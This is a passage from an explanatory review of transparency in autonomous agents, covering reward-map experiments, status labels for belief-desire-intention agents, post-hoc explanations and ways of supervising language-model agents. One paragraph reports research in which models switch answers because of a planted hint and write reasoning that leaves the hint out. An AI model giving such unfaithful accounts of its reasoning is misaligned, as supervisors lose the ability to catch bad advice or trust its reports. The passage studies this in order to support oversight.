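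Fifty-one people did the grid task and 47 did a similar task in which the reward depended on colour. The analysis included 45 from each. People ranked features by importance and planned a route, which the researchers scored as

1 − (best possible reward − person's reward) ÷ (best possible reward − worst possible reward)

For example, someone who collected 2 when the best route was worth 4 and the worst was worth −4 would score 0.75. The table shows correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

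| Reward function | Distortion and correct ranking | Distortion and route score | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random rewards | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, rewards that change gradually | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colours, gradual | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, uneven | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

People understood the rewards less well when the map was more distorted. Workload rose with complexity, and the increase was significant in both tasks once the analysis combined the two reward functions and allowed for differences between people.

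The link between distortion and understanding is not very surprising, because a map grouped by column contains little information about the rewards. Even someone who read it perfectly would rank the rewards badly. The workload result is more useful to designers, who could set a limit on complexity and then look for the least distorted map within that limit.

In the colour task, the map was separate from the grid where people planned their route. Sanneman and colleagues think the extra step this added may partly explain the weak results for routes. The separate text area in the second IMPACT experiment may have caused a similar problem.

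These experiments tested how much Level 2 information to show, so they don't validate the three levels. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, a doctoral thesis that brings this work together, Sanneman (2023) concludes that abstractions are promising but have to suit the user and the task. The workload findings are less favourable than those from the Army's experiments, where workload usually didn't rise. The Army's displays often saved people a calculation or a search through messages, whereas a map of rewards was something extra to study.

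### Agents with reasons that a program can read

*Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) reviews ways for agents to explain their behaviour. It places the SAT model among methods for "deliberative" agents, which keep a model of the world and plan ahead, and says that the SAT model depends on the belief-desire-intention framework. It also calls the SAT model "domain-specific", meaning that the model relies on knowledge of one setting. That label fits a particular SAT display better than the model itself, since researchers have used the same three levels for infantry robots, ships and cars.

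Belief-desire-intention agents are relatively easy to explain because they store their beliefs and goals as symbols. A program can look up the ones that led to an action and put them into a sentence. But the stored information isn't always enough. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) points out that CAN, a language for describing such agents, deleted a task in the same way whether it had succeeded or failed.

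They added four task labels (pending, active, success and failure) and an estimate of progress. If a plan takes four steps and the agent is on the third, its progress is 75 percent. If that step fails and the agent switches to the second step of a five-step plan, progress falls to 40 percent. The estimate is based on steps rather than time, so a drone could be at 75 percent with its longest flight still ahead.

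The agent can also alert a person when it forms a certain belief. In the example, a drone with engine trouble lands and sends its coordinates to a teammate. A software check of all 44 states the example could reach showed that finished tasks are always labelled as successes and blocked ones as failures.

This is mostly SAT Level 1 information, although Archibald and colleagues don't build on the SAT model. A designer would want a usability experiment to show that people understand a status label, and also proof that the label is always right, which the experiment can't provide.

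### When the displayed reason did not drive the action

The SAT model assumes that an agent has reasons that an interface can display. The squad robot had such reasons, so the motivator icon on its display showed a factor that had actually influenced its choice.

A neural network trained to drive the same robot might have no list of motivators, because none of its millions of numerical weights has to represent "save time". The designer would need a second process to produce a reason for the robot's actions, and that reason could be plausible but wrong.

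As Sado and colleagues explain, such "post-hoc" explanations don't have to follow the process that led to the decision. In one project they describe, Ehsan and colleagues recorded people explaining their moves in the video game Frogger, then trained a network to produce similar explanations for an agent's moves. If the agent jumps left, the network might generate the explanation that the agent was avoiding a car, because a person who jumped left would often give that reason, but the agent may have jumped for another reason.

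This problem can also affect language models that write out their reasoning. Research from 2025 and 2026 has found that the written reasoning can omit what drove the answer. In a typical test, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert prefers answer C. Models often switch to C and then justify it with arguments about the subject, without mentioning the hint. The written reasoning can still be informative, particularly when a model needs the written steps to solve the problem, but designers shouldn't assume it is complete.

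This matters because people in the Army's experiments caught bad advice by comparing the agent's reasons with what they knew. Suppose a convoy agent recommends a detour and displays "Dense Fog", but would have recommended it in any weather because its training data favoured that road. An operator who knows there is fog will find the reason convincing, so the display makes a bad recommendation harder to catch even though the statement about fog is true.

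False reasons are also a problem after an accident. According to Skraaning and colleagues, the engineering body IEEE has been developing a transparency standard that covers accident investigators and lawyers as well as users. Archibald and colleagues take from it a definition of transparency that requires information to be honest and relevant to the causes of a decision. A fluent explanation from a separate program could meet a user's expectations and still fail that requirement.

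Developers can test a reason by changing it, for example by removing the fog from the input to see whether the agent still recommends the detour. Debrief, a system that Sado and colleagues also review, similarly replayed variations of a situation to find out which factors had changed a simulated pilot's decision. The test isn't conclusive, because an agent with two good reasons for a detour may keep recommending it after one of them is gone. To check for this, developers would have to remove both reasons.

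Another option is to build the reasons into the agent. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents to estimate several kinds of reward separately, such as the gold they might collect and the harm a monster might do. These estimates help determine the agent's choice, so displaying them would be more like displaying the squad robot's motivators, though it would not show how the agent arrived at each estimate.

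Sanneman and Shah recognise part of this problem, pointing out that a system can classify well but explain its classifications badly, and that people need to know how well it does each. The trust questionnaires in the SAT experiments mostly do not separate trust in the agent from trust in its explanations. For example, an operator may have good reason to trust a robot's driving but not its explanation of why it turned.

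### Language-model agents and groups of agents

The SAT levels could also help someone supervise a language-model agent, such as one that repairs software. At Level 1, the agent would show which files it has changed and what it plans to change next. At Level 2, it would give the reason for each change, and at Level 3, it would predict which tests will pass and what might break.

It would be safer to take the information for the three levels from different sources. The software that runs the agent can record its commands and file changes, so Level 1 doesn't have to depend on the agent's own description of what it did. A supervisor can check Level 3 forecasts later against what happened. If the agent says it is 90 percent sure about each of 100 repairs and only 70 work, the supervisor can see that it is overconfident. The agent's Level 2 reasons are harder to check, so the display should label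 them as the agent's own account and link them to evidence such as an error message.

These are design suggestions rather than results. Sanneman and colleagues tested their abstractions on small grids and sets of colours, but hope to extend them to large language models.

Woodgate, Collins and colleagues argue in *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems* that people can't always work out how a multi-agent system will behave by examining each agent separately. They mention that one way to make a system transparent to people is to display its current actions, plans, reasoning and predicted outcomes, which are close to the SAT levels. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test whether such displays work.

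For example, one software agent might delay a change until a second finishes testing, while the second waits for that change. Each agent's goal, reason and forecast could look sensible on its own, but the work would never finish. A supervisor would need to see that the agents are waiting for each other, and the three levels of information about each agent might not make this clear.

Woodgate and colleagues also warn that giving agents more information about one another can make the overall result worse, because each may use it to pursue its own aims. A designer therefore has to decide separately what to show the supervisor and what to share among the agents.
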